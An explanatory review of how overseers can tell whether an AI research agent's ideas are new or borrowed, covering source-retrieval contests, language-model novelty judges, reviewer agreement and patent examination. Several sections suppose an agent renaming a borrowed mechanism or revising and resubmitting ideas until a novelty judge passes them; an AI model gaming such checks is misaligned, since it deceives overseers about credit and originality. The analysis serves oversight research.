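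The last row gives the results of searching for sources by matching numbers, the clue that gave away "Contextual Horizons". Language models seldom change numbers when they paraphrase, but this method found only about a fifth of the sources. Numbers are evidently better for confirming a source than for finding one.

Recall at 100 looks excellent, but a person or program then has to compare the paper with 100 candidates. If each comparison independently had a 1% chance of wrongly declaring a match, an original paper would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match among ten candidates and a 63% chance among 100. Longer lists include more of the sources but require much more careful comparisons.

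The competition cannot show how often that would happen, because all 200 papers in the main test had sources. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) had announced a plan to include some authentic papers, for which the right answer would be that the collection contains no source.

### Why did the winning program do so well?

Ordinary methods performed similarly in the PAN test and in Gupta and Pruthi's, although the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. BM25 put 78% of the sources in its top 100 at PAN, and GPT-4o's searches found the source perhaps 77% of the time in Gupta and Pruthi's earlier test. The PAN winner's 96% is the surprising result.

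This is largely because the PAN papers kept their sources' vocabulary. About two thirds of them included material from physics, and nearly a third from computer science. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think BM25 did well because technical terms in such fields often survive even heavy paraphrasing. The models were told to paraphrase but weren't told to replace the terminology, whereas GPT-4o was told to replace it in the earlier test.

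The organisers also selected papers whose sources a program could find. They started with 898 usable papers and removed the shorter ones. Two language models then scored the rest, adding points for searchable clues and for clues spread across several sections, and deducting points from papers that were too obvious or "nearly unrecoverable". A third model used those scores to choose the final 200. This is a sensible way to build a competition, but the 96% therefore applies to papers in which clues remain.

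The collection made the task easier too. It held only 100,000 papers, whereas OpenScholar searches 45 million, and the winning team could tune its program on 200 practice papers it made from the same collection. The collection was also certain to include the sources. An overseer has no such guarantee, especially in alignment research, where the source may be a forum post that no index of papers includes.

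Renaming an idea throughout leaves much less to search for. "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", the proposal with the "resonance graph", shares the phrase "uncertainty quantification" with its source's subtitle. But that phrase names the topic, so a search for it returns many papers that use other methods.

AAR papers could fall anywhere between these two tests. An agent that has just read a paper may keep many of its terms, and a program like the winner's would then have a good chance of finding that paper. If an agent instead reconstructs an idea from training and coins its own names, it may keep only the vocabulary of the topic. Restating the core mechanism in plain words, and in the vocabulary of neighbouring fields, before searching should help in that case, but none of these tests measured how much.

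### When the source may no longer be there

Greiner-Petter and colleagues built a second set of papers with fewer controls, which they considered more realistic. For each new paper, they gave the same model three whole papers to combine, with guidance only on length. They did not select the results for findable clues, and had 543 papers after removing faulty outputs.

BM25's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.832 on the main set to 0.570 on this one, and its recall at 100 fell from 0.782 to 0.734. But several competing programs had higher recall on this set than on the main one. For one that combined BM25 with embeddings, recall at 10 rose from 0.612 to 0.774, though its mean reciprocal rank fell. These are corrected figures, since the first published version included invalid papers. The likely reason for the mixed results is that this set has more very easy papers and more very hard ones,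 because the model could use a source heavily, ignore it or make things up.

A low score on this set is hard to interpret because recall counts every paper in the prompt as a true source, whether or not the model used any of its ideas. If the model used nothing from one of its three papers, a search program that doesn't find that paper has made no mistake, but its recall still drops. Greiner-Petter and colleagues question whether some of the generated papers contain enough traceable material to count as plagiarism, so they left the set out of the main ranking.

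Even the main set contains one such case, a paper about digital health tools and mental well-being. Its supposed sources were a study of AI-supported video production and a study of image-recognition models, and no program found either. The organisers read the paper, found no obvious connection to either source, and concluded that the model had apparently made up the whole paper.

The same uncertainty applies to an AAR's reading log. A paper the agent opened is a good candidate for the source of its idea, but the agent may have taken nothing from it, so someone still has to compare the paper's core mechanism with the idea's.

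## Can a language model judge whether an idea is new?

Few overseers have time to compare every AAR paper with a hundred candidate sources, so developers often use a novelty judge, a language model that rates how new an idea is, usually with access to a literature search. Many idea-generating systems contain one. *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes software that searches paper databases for each candidate hypothesis, drops those that overlap with earlier work and writes a whole paper about the most promising one left. A poor judge at that stage affects which ideas people see.

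### How one novelty checker works

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a program called the Idea Novelty Checker. Given the invented method "resonance auditing", it would work like this:

1. A language model turns the idea into keywords and into titles that a related paper might have, and searches Semantic Scholar for them. Another search takes the whole description and looks for similar passages of about 500 words.
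2. The program compares embeddings and keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea.
3. A language model re-ranks those papers by how well they match the idea's facets, which are its application, purpose, mechanism and method of evaluation. The top ten go forward.
4. A language model reads the idea, the ten titles and abstracts, and 15 examples labelled by experts. It then answers "novel" or "not novel" and gives reasons.

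The re-ranking puts papers that match on every facet first, then papers with the same application and purpose. A paper that shares only the mechanism ranks lower, so a source from questionnaire design might not reach the top ten. Even if it did, the verdict could still be "novel", because Shahid and colleagues count an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one facet, or takes a known approach to a new field. That definition is reasonable for choosing what to work on but too broad for finding an uncredited mechanism.

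Shahid and colleagues report about 13% higher agreement with experts than existing approaches. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The checker agreed with the experts on 26 of 32 test ideas, or 81%. Chance agreement would be about 54%, which gives a kappa of 0.59 (0.27 / 0.46). The 13% gain is relative to the novelty prompt from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's idea-generating software, which had a kappa of 0.52. That prompt agreed with the experts on 25 of the 32 ideas, so the gain amounts to about one idea.

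Both prompts also received the same ten papers for each idea, so the 13% doesn't measure whether the checker searches better. The experts were two of the paper's authors. They labelled both the test ideas and the 15 examples, and the same program generated many of the ideas in both groups. This probably helped the checker.

A separate test shows how much the choice of papers matters. Shahid and colleagues ran the checker on 58 ideas that were not novel, 45 of them from published papers. It labeled 52 of the 58 "not novel" when papers were re-ranked by facets, but only eight when they were re-ranked by general relevance. Yet the two versions' ten-paper lists shared about eight papers. Presumably the paper that showed an idea wasn't new was often one of the two that differed. The test included no original ideas, so it doesn't measure how many of those the full version would wrongly reject.

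### Agreement with reviewers who may be wrong

A language model can also judge the novelty of a finished paper instead of a short idea. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The system collects the works that a submission cites, adds the results of five keyword searches and picks the 20 closest papers. It extracts each paper's methods, problems, datasets, results, evaluations and claims of novelty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compares each of the submission's claimed contributions with the most similar earlier work. It also reads the sentences in which the submission cites that work, to separate the differences that the submission's authors claim from those it finds itself.

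The search is the weak point for an overseer. A disguised derivative paper does not cite its source, so the software would have to find that source by keyword. When Afzal and colleagues searched by keyword alone, without the cited works, only 32% of the original top ten papers remained.

On 182 submissions, the software reached the same conclusion about novelty as the human reviewers 75.3% of the time, and its reasoning matched theirs 86.5% of the time. Two human reviewers of the same paper agreed less often, on 62.8% of conclusions and 65.1% of reasoning. But GPT-4.1 rewrote the human reviews into tidy reference texts, wrote the software's assessments and scored the match, which may have inflated the result. Afzal and colleagues also designed the prompt after studying reviews of the same 182 papers. Three PhD students who compared assessments side by side provide some independent support.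 They preferred the software's assessment to the human reviewer's 36% of the time and called 41% of the comparisons a tie.

The software's errors were mostly too favourable, which is the worse kind of error for an overseer. It was more favourable than the reviewer in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in 3.0%. When human reviewers were compared with each other, these figures were 6.7% and 15.0%.

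High agreement with reviewers shows that a judge applies roughly the same standard as they do, and so could save them some work. It doesn't show that the judge can find hidden sources, because reviewers may have missed them too. Suppose 24 of 100 papers are derivative, and reviewers notice only six of them. A judge that always answers "new" agrees with the reviewers on 94 papers, while a perfect judge, which catches all 24, agrees with them on only 82, so a developer who chose by agreement would pick the useless judge. Measuring recall requires cases whose sources somebody has confirmed, such as those in Gupta and Pruthi's study.

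### The AI Scientist's novelty check

Sakana AI's AI Scientist labels each of its ideas as novel or not before running experiments. A language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, compares the idea with the papers it finds, and repeats this until it reaches a decision or runs out of rounds.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system independently. They gave it working code for a simple recommender system, two seed ideas and the goal of reducing energy use, and it proposed ten ideas. They found that the system's novelty check relied on simplistic keyword searches and wrongly labelled several ideas as novel. One was "micro-batching for energy-efficient SGD", although micro-batching is a well-established part of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a model in small steps. Micro-batching splits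 the data for each step into smaller pieces.

This idea's title contains the technique's usual name, so nobody had disguised it. Several of the other titles also attach "energy-efficient" to a known technique, such as pruning or quantization. A checker that accepts a new purpose as novelty could pass all of these. Beel and colleagues found that the novelty label affects what the system does next, while the scores it gives each idea for interest and feasibility do not. The papers it then wrote had a median of five citations, so they would have given a reader little help in spotting the mistake.

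This was an early system running on a 2024 model. But when Shahid and colleagues tried the AI Scientist's prompt on their 32 ideas, it reached no decision on 18 of them, which then counted as "not novel". Its kappa was 0.05, barely better than chance.

### Benchmarks from 2026

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, a test built from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to ICLR 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a grade from 1 ("not novel") to 5, based on scores from reviewers who largely agreed. The model sees each idea with the titles and abstracts of related works, of which there are about 25 on average, and has to predict the grade.

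GPT-5, the best of seven models, scored 17.2 out of 100 on macro-F1. This measure gives each of the five grades a score, which falls when the model misses ideas with that grade or assigns the grade wrongly, and then averages the five scores. None of the models identified any of the 15 "not novel" ideas in the test set. They mostly gave grades of 3 or 4, even though their explanations covered most of the reviewers' points about what was already known.

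The best models were off by an average of 0.93 points on Schopf and Färber's test set, while a program that always answered 3 would be off by 0.86. Schopf and Färber find the size of the models' errors, which averaged about one point, somewhat reassuring.

Later results are higher but still low. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) describes a predictor trained on graded examples that uses a model's internal activity. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, reports that this predictor scores between 20.0 and 25.2, and reached 24.3 using only the written ratings of several current models. Even these scores may be inflated, because newer models' training data probably includes many of the papers. Zyskind's check for this flagged 72% of top-graded ideas and 33% of bottom-graded ones, so familiarity alone could help a predictor guess the grade.

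*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) used newer papers and an easier question, whether a given idea is novel. It compared 154 highly rated ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had praised as original with 145 poorly rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed, and separately with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. With the standard prompt, the best of six judges, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.5 on the human papers and 88.9 when the AI ideas replaced the weaker papers. Nobody had checked most of the AI ideas individually, but a professor who compared 30 of them with the human ideas, without knowing which was which, preferred the human idea every time.

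Small changes in the prompt's wording had large effects. With one prompt, the judge had to pick which of two ideas reviewers had found novel. With another, it had to pick which idea was novel, with no mention of reviewers. On pairs of one human and one AI idea, GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two prompts 55.8% of the time. At least one verdict in each of those cases must be wrong, whether or not the labels are correct.

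A literature search helped less than one might expect, and sometimes it made judgments worse. One judge correctly rejected an idea as a broad mix of known components, but decided it was novel after seeing related papers that did not contain the whole mix. In another case, a judge made the opposite mistake, rejecting a new combination after reading separate papers about its two parts.

Specialised checkers did worse than simple prompts. The team behind the paper tested the Idea Novelty Checker, which four of them had helped to build, and the AI Scientist's check, both on newer models. Their cheapest simple prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points, for as little as 1/32 of the cost.

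The newest models can also make original work sound old. Zyskind asked six of them about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models were trained. When asked for a yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%, and usually said that earlier work had mostly answered the question. An overseer who asks an open-ended question could therefore reject good work that the same model would have judged new if asked for a yes or no.

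### Choosing ideas with a judge

If an AAR drafts many ideas and keeps the ones that a novelty judge scores highly, as in two of the runs by Chen and colleagues, it will select for whatever raises the score, which may not be novelty.

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that two language models favored AI-written research questions more often than human experts did. They reconstructed the research questions behind recent computer science papers, then gave models the background literature and had them write five questions. For 50 cases, judges compared the best of GPT-5.5's five questions with the original, scoring how non-obvious each was. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%. Two human experts, who did not know which question was which, preferred the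 original in 78% and 56% of cases. The experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so their judgments are noisy too. They said many of the generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and stayed close to the background papers.

A judge that rewards the language of research gaps will tend to select ideas written in that language. By the same reasoning, a judge that mistakes unfamiliar terms for new methods would favour an AAR that often coins new terms, though none of these studies tested this directly.

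Repeated attempts weaken even an unbiased judge. If a derivative idea passes one check with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Gupta and Pruthi's test on deliberate copies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search engine recognised 51.3% of them, so about 49% would have passed as new. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.51³, or about 87%.

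Letting an AAR resubmit ideas can undo most of the benefit of filtering. Suppose 24% of its ideas are derivative, and the judge passes 49% of these and 90% of the original ones. After one check, about 15% of the accepted ideas are derivative. If the AAR can submit every idea up to three times, the share rises to about 22%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the effect depends on why:

| How three attempts are related | Chance that at least one passes |
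|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 49% chance | 87% |
| The judge gives the same verdict every time | 49% |
| Some ideas always pass and some never do | 64% |
| The agent learns from each rejection | 98% |

Under the third row's assumptions, 30% of derivative ideas always pass, perhaps because their sources are missing from the index, and 30% always fail. The other 40% pass just under half the time, which keeps the overall rate for a single attempt at 49%. In the last row, the assumed chance of passing rises from 49% to 70% and then to 85% as the agent revises its text.

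When an agent resubmits the same idea to an unchanged judge, the simple formula is too pessimistic because the judge's verdicts are correlated. If the judge explains its rejections, the formula becomes too optimistic, because an agent that is told which paper matches also learns which resemblance to remove. Even without intending to deceive anyone, the agent may revise the text to meet the objection, as authors do after peer review, and change the description but not the method.

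An overseer can reverse the rule and reject an idea if any of three checks fails. If the checks are independent, a derivative idea would then pass only 12% of the time. An original idea with a 90% chance of passing each check would pass all three 73% of the time, so the stricter rule would reject about a quarter of such ideas. Correlation between the checks reduces the benefit here as well, because a derivative idea whose source no search can find will pass all three.

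### Judging the mechanism or the overall impression

Novelty judges also use different rubrics. Under a general rubric, the judge rates how original an idea is, perhaps from 1 to 5. Under a rubric based on the core mechanism, the judge is given an earlier paper and decides whether its mechanism matches the new idea's. "Resonance auditing" might get a 4 on the general rubric for its unusual name and confident framing, but its mechanism would completely match the one in the "paraphrase spread" paper.

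Zyskind asked six current models to grade the novelty of research questions and to estimate the probability that someone had already studied them. Published papers had answered 40 of the questions, and the other 40 were altered versions that no known paper had answered. With each question, the models received four papers on the same topic, but never the paper with the answer. When an answered question was compared with an open one, the answered question got the higher probability 84% of the time. It got the lower novelty grade only 52% of the time, which is almost the same as guessing.

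The general grade seems to depend largely on which papers the model sees. GPT-6 Astra gave the answered questions an average novelty grade of 3.42 when the answering paper was missing from its list, but gave the open questions only 2.55 when the most closely related paper was on the list. A judge like this would reward an AAR whose source is hard to find.

Asking the more specific question also has a limit, because the models relied partly on memory. When Astra could recall the missing paper, it correctly classified the research question as already studied 92% of the time, compared with only 21% (three of 14 cases) when it could not. An obscure workshop paper is likely to be one it cannot recall.

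Models did better when they compared an idea with a named paper. Zyskind had three models check their own claims that a cited paper nearly answered a question, by considering the task, method, outcome and study design. The models withdrew 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. However, one of the three, GPT-6 Astra, had also decided which claims counted as wrong.

Other specific instructions have helped in some settings. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that scoring narrowness separately brought the AI judges closer to the experts. Sternlicht and colleagues normally warned their judges not to credit a string of common methods as novel. When they removed the warning and the instructions that came with it, every judge did worse at choosing between a human idea and an AI idea, by about 5 to 13 points. The effect was mixed when the judges assessed ideas one at a time.

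Rewriting each idea under the headings "purpose" and "mechanism" did not help by itself. Most of Sternlicht and colleagues' single-idea scores changed very little, and a few fell by 6 to 8 points. The judge still had to decide whether the idea was novel in general, without a particular paper to compare it with.

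## How reliable are experts as judges of novelty?

Most tests of novelty judges treat human experts' verdicts as the right answers. An overseer could also ask a few experts to read an AAR's paper instead of using software. Both approaches depend on how well experts can tell a new idea from an old one.

### Experts rated AI ideas as more novel

The debate about AI-written research ideas largely began with *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which relied on expert reviewers. Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 researchers in natural language processing write one idea each, on topics such as factuality or coding, and their software generated AI ideas on the same topics. This produced three sets of 49 ideas: the human ideas, the AI ideas that the software ranked highest, and the AI ideas that Si picked by hand. The two AI sets had 17 ideas in common.

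A language model rewrote every idea in the same format and style, so that the writing would not give away its origin. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, which is no better than guessing. The ideas then went to 79 reviewers, 24 of whom had also written one. Each idea had two to four reviewers, and nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews and scored novelty from 1 to 10:

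| Set of ideas | Average novelty score |
|---|---|
| Written by human experts | 4.84 |
| Written by AI, ranked by the software | 5.64 |
| Written by AI, picked by a person | 5.81 |

The AI ideas kept their lead whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. On their scale, a 5 means an idea is too close to existing ones to make a new paper, and a 6 means it is probably different enough. The average AI idea was therefore closer to being publishable.

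The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The software had 4,000 rough ideas per topic to choose from. So the study is a poor guide to whether AI is more original than people at their best. The scores are still useful for studying how experts judge novelty, because later work gives two ways to check them.

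### The scores fell when people carried out the ideas

In the first check, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them a human or AI idea from the earlier study, within topics the researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

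| Ideas | Novelty score as a proposal | Novelty score as a finished project |
|---|---|---|
| 19 human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| 24 AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by a full point, while the human ideas' scores barely fell. The two groups' final scores do not differ significantly, but the sizes of their drops do (p = 0.025).

The core methods had stayed the same, so the lower novelty score must have come from what the reviewers saw or how they judged it. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects considered more factors, especially the rigour of the experiments and whether the method worked. Whether a method works doesn't affect whether it is new, but ideas whose effectiveness scores fell also tended to lose points for novelty (correlation 0.43), so some reviewers may have let their general disappointment affect the novelty score. A finished paper may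 also reveal a resemblance to existing work that wasn't clear in the proposal, for example when it has to compare the method with existing ones. The study can't separate these explanations.

The scores for individual ideas are more worrying. An idea's novelty score as a proposal had almost no correlation with the novelty score later reviewers gave the finished project (−0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ones). With only 43 ideas, the study could have missed a modest correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

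### Two questions about one proposal

The second check uses the "resonance graph" proposal, which Gupta and Pruthi's expert traced to a 2023 paper. Si and colleagues published the proposal's three original reviews, and all three reviewers had given it a 6 for novelty.

One reviewer wrote that they "haven't seen (and couldn't find)" earlier work with exactly the same idea. This reviewer knew that other methods estimate uncertainty from the consistency of several answers, but had not seen anyone construct a resonance graph and use its properties, which is the part the proposal had renamed. The other two reviewers compared the proposal to self-consistency, a well-known technique that samples several answers and checks whether they agree, and one of them also mentioned SelfCheckGPT, a related method. All three recognised the idea's family of methods, but none of them named the source paper, which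 had been online for about a year.

The two groups of experts had been working under very different instructions:

| | Si and colleagues | Gupta and Pruthi |
|---|---|---|
| Main question about originality | How novel is this? | Where is this from? |
| What the experts should assume | Nothing in particular | The proposal probably rephrases existing work |
| When they had to name earlier papers | When they gave a low novelty score | When they claimed a close match |
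| Other things to score | Excitement, feasibility, effectiveness and overall quality | None |

Gupta and Pruthi also told their experts to concentrate on the section describing the proposed method and skip everything after it, and gave them two worked examples of a proposal matched to its sources. This directs attention to the core mechanism, whereas the motivation, the vocabulary and the reviewer's enthusiasm can also influence a general novelty score.

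The question probably made some of the difference, but this is one proposal, and the experts who traced it also had practical advice and only one score to give. Neither study ran a proper test, which would give experts the same documents, including some known to be original, and randomly assign half of the experts to each question.

### How often do reviewers agree?

If experts could measure novelty well, two of them would usually give the same idea similar scores. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) checked this for 98 ideas from the 2024 study. Two reviewers of the same idea gave it the same novelty score 19.6% of the time and were within one point 49.1% of the time. Their scores differed by an average of 1.8 points, more than twice the gap between the average scores of AI and human ideas.

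A standard measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement between reviewers with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The novelty scores had an alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If we treat this as the reliability *r* of a single review, the average of *n* independent reviews has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Three reviews would reach 0.5, and ten would reach about 0.77. An overseer who wants a dependable average would therefore need far more reviewers than a conference normally provides.

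AI judges don't obviously agree with each other any better. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched a large archive of preprints and decided whether each of 415 proposed experiments was distinct from existing work. Opus judged 28 to be close to something published, and Sol judged 117 to be. Their kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.27.

The best evidence on whole papers comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23% (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

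Those figures sound low because both committees reject most papers. In 2021 they accepted 22.7% on average. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

These committees were judging overall quality, of which novelty is only a part. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three components:

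score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of the three components were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once leniency is removed, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Cortes and Lawrence name novelty as an example of a subjective criterion and rigour as a more objective one. That fits the results for research ideas, where reviewers have no experiments to look at. Si and colleagues tested overall agreement by having half of the reviewers pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same measure gave 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021. *NoveltyScope* (2026) cites a study that also found low agreement among reviewers of the same grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health.

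Reviewers agree more about novelty at the extremes, but it is hard to tell whether they are judging novelty there or overall quality. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) used papers from two years of the ICLR conference that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. Sorting these papers by technical novelty matched sorting them by acceptance 93.5% of the time, and sorting by empirical novelty matched it 97.0% of the time. This may be because original papers really are better. Originality and quality often go together in human research, so a reviewer who uses quality as a guide to originality does little harm. But an AAR can carry out a borrowed idea very competently, and the same habit would then make the idea look new.

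Agreement among experts would not prove them right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees both chose papers by the number of references, they would be consistent but not correct. The three reviewers of the "resonance graph" proposal agreed perfectly and were still wrong. Averaging more reviews reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't help when none of the reviewers knows the earlier work.

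### Three ways to misjudge an idea

An expert can mistake old work for new because they don't know the source. They can also make the opposite error, by marking down a new idea because it is unfamiliar or calling it obvious once somebody has explained it. A remedy for the first error can therefore make the second worse.

Whether a reviewer misses a source depends on what they have read. The median reviewer in the 2024 study had read several papers on the topic but had never published one on it. Even committees of specialists overlook things. After NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers why pairs of committees had disagreed. About half of the answers were that the paper was borderline, but in some cases one committee had found a serious problem the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work.

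Reviewers can also leave novelty unmentioned, which makes it unclear whether they checked. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) measures disagreement from the sentences in reviews, and it counts such silence as tacit approval with a neutral score of 0. That rule is workable for a statistic, but an overseer should not treat silence as a finding that no earlier source exists.

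Experts can recognise an old technique under a new name if they already know the technique. One proposal in the 2024 study used "probabilistic opinion pooling" to combine conflicting answers to a question. The software in *Navigating Ideation Space* failed to connect this with the classical literature on "linear opinion pooling" and gave the proposal 9.79 out of 10 for novelty. The human reviewers, according to the same paper, recognised a known technique in a new setting and gave it 5.67. But 5.67 is slightly above the average for all 98 ideas, so someone who saw only the score, without the name of the older technique, would not learn that the technique was old.

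The best-known evidence that experts mark down unfamiliar work comes from grant review. In 2016 Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl published an experiment at a medical school in which 142 researchers evaluated randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. The team measured each short proposal's novelty by how many of its subject keyword pairs had never appeared together in the literature. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws.

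This seems to contradict Si and colleagues, whose reviewers gave higher overall scores to ideas they considered novel, with a correlation of 0.73. But Si and colleagues asked reviewers to rate novelty, while Boudreau's team calculated it from keywords. Reviewers may well like ideas that seem fresh and still be wary of ideas far from anything they know. If so, they would rate a familiar method with an attractive new name especially highly.

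New work can also take years to be recognised. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined papers published in 2001 and called a paper novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first few years, but more likely after 15 years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. This is indirect evidence about how experts judge novelty, because citations also reflect how useful people find a paper. The measure would also give high scores to an AAR that often combines distant fields, whether or not the combinations are any good.

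The third error is a form of hindsight bias, which the law professor Gregory Mandel demonstrated with mock jurors in 2006. Some read about a technical problem and judged whether a solution would have been obvious, while others also learned what the inventor had done. Jurors who knew the invention were far more likely to call it obvious, and telling them to avoid hindsight made little difference. Experts who search for sources run the same risk, because combining the two halves of a method can look trivial once they have found a separate paper for each. Some of the suspicions that source authors rejected in Gupta and Pruthi's study may have been errors of this kind.

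### How patent examiners separate the questions

Patent offices have long had to deal with these errors, because a patent on an old idea can cost other people money. Their rules divide novelty into smaller questions and require a search before anyone answers them.

A patent examiner starts by breaking the claimed invention into its elements and searching earlier publications for them. The European Patent Office's search report labels each document X if it defeats a claim by itself, Y if it does so in combination with another document, and A if it is only background. The X and Y labels resemble scores of 5 and 4 on Gupta and Pruthi's scale. In the United States, applicants must also disclose earlier work that they know to be relevant, but they don't have to search for it.

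A claim lacks novelty only if a single earlier document discloses every element. Applied to "resonance auditing", the comparison would look like this:

| Element of the method | "Paraphrase spread" paper | Invented paper that repeats a question unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question in many phrasings | Yes | No |
| Collect the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how much they vary | Yes | Yes |
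| Flag the answer if they vary widely | Yes | Yes |

The "paraphrase spread" paper has all four elements, so the method is not new, regardless of its name or how exciting the write-up is. If the examiner had found only the other paper, the method would be new, but it might still be obvious.

European patent examiners usually judge obviousness in fixed steps meant to limit hindsight. They choose the closest earlier document, identify what the invention adds to it, and state the problem that this addition solves without hinting at the solution. Then they ask whether a skilled person *would* have made the change, which is a stricter test than whether they *could* have. If the addition is rewording the question put to a model, the problem might be that the model often repeats the same false answer to the same question. An examiner who calls rewording obvious needs a reason why a researcher would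 have tried it, such as the similar practice in questionnaire design. American courts also consider evidence from before the invention, such as a long-standing need or other people's failed attempts.

The separation also protects unfamiliar ideas to some extent, because an examiner doesn't score how exciting an invention is and so doesn't penalize an approach for being odd.

Patent examiners have limited time, and courts and patent offices later cancel some patents because of documents the examiner missed. Mandel's results also suggest that people find it hard to follow a rule against hindsight. And an earlier document usually defeats a patent claim whether the inventor copied it or had never heard of it. The procedure can therefore help an overseer decide whether an idea is new to the world, but not whether the AAR took it from someone.

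### Did the experts fail, or the task?

A defender of the reviewers in the 2024 study could object that they were asked to give an opinion, not to search for sources, so we can infer little about what experts can do from the source they missed.

The objection is mostly right, but reviewers were encouraged on the review form to look for related papers and told to count everything online before July 2024 as existing work. Many of them searched, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not novel. The reviewer who "couldn't find" the source of the resonance graph had apparently looked for one.

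The form asked for similar papers only if the score was low, so a reviewer could give a high score, such as a 6, without opening a single paper. Reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review and had five qualities to score, which left little time for a search that the form didn't require. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, by contrast, experts had to produce a source to support the verdict that the researchers were looking for.

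Experts are still unreliable detectors when given a better task. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, about a third of the suspicions that source authors answered did not hold up. At NeurIPS, where the review form asks about originality, some committees overlooked prior work that another committee found. Whatever their instructions, people can only recognise papers they know or manage to find.

So an overseer can check a source that an expert names, but when the expert finds nothing, the value of that result depends on the recall of the search. Suppose that 24% of papers are derivative, as in Gupta and Pruthi's sample, and that the expert never names a false source:

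| Recall of the expert's search | Chance that a paper is derivative after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% (no real search) | 24% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 6% |

A high novelty score from someone who did not search belongs near the top of this table. A long search by a specialist should do better, but how much better is unknown. Gupta and Pruthi gave the experts none of their deliberate copies, so they could not measure the experts' recall.

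## What do priority disputes show about telling copying from independent discovery?

When a search finds an earlier paper with the same core mechanism, the overseer knows that the idea isn't new, but not whether the AAR took it from that paper. Scientists have argued over this question for centuries in priority disputes, where two people claim the same discovery and often one accuses the other of copying. Historians have since examined the private papers behind several of these disputes, so we can see which evidence was useful.

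### How often do people make the same discovery separately?

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. In 1957 another sociologist, Robert Merton, explained that scientists fight over such cases because anyone can use a result once it is public, and its discoverer keeps only other people's recognition. By 1961 he had assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery.

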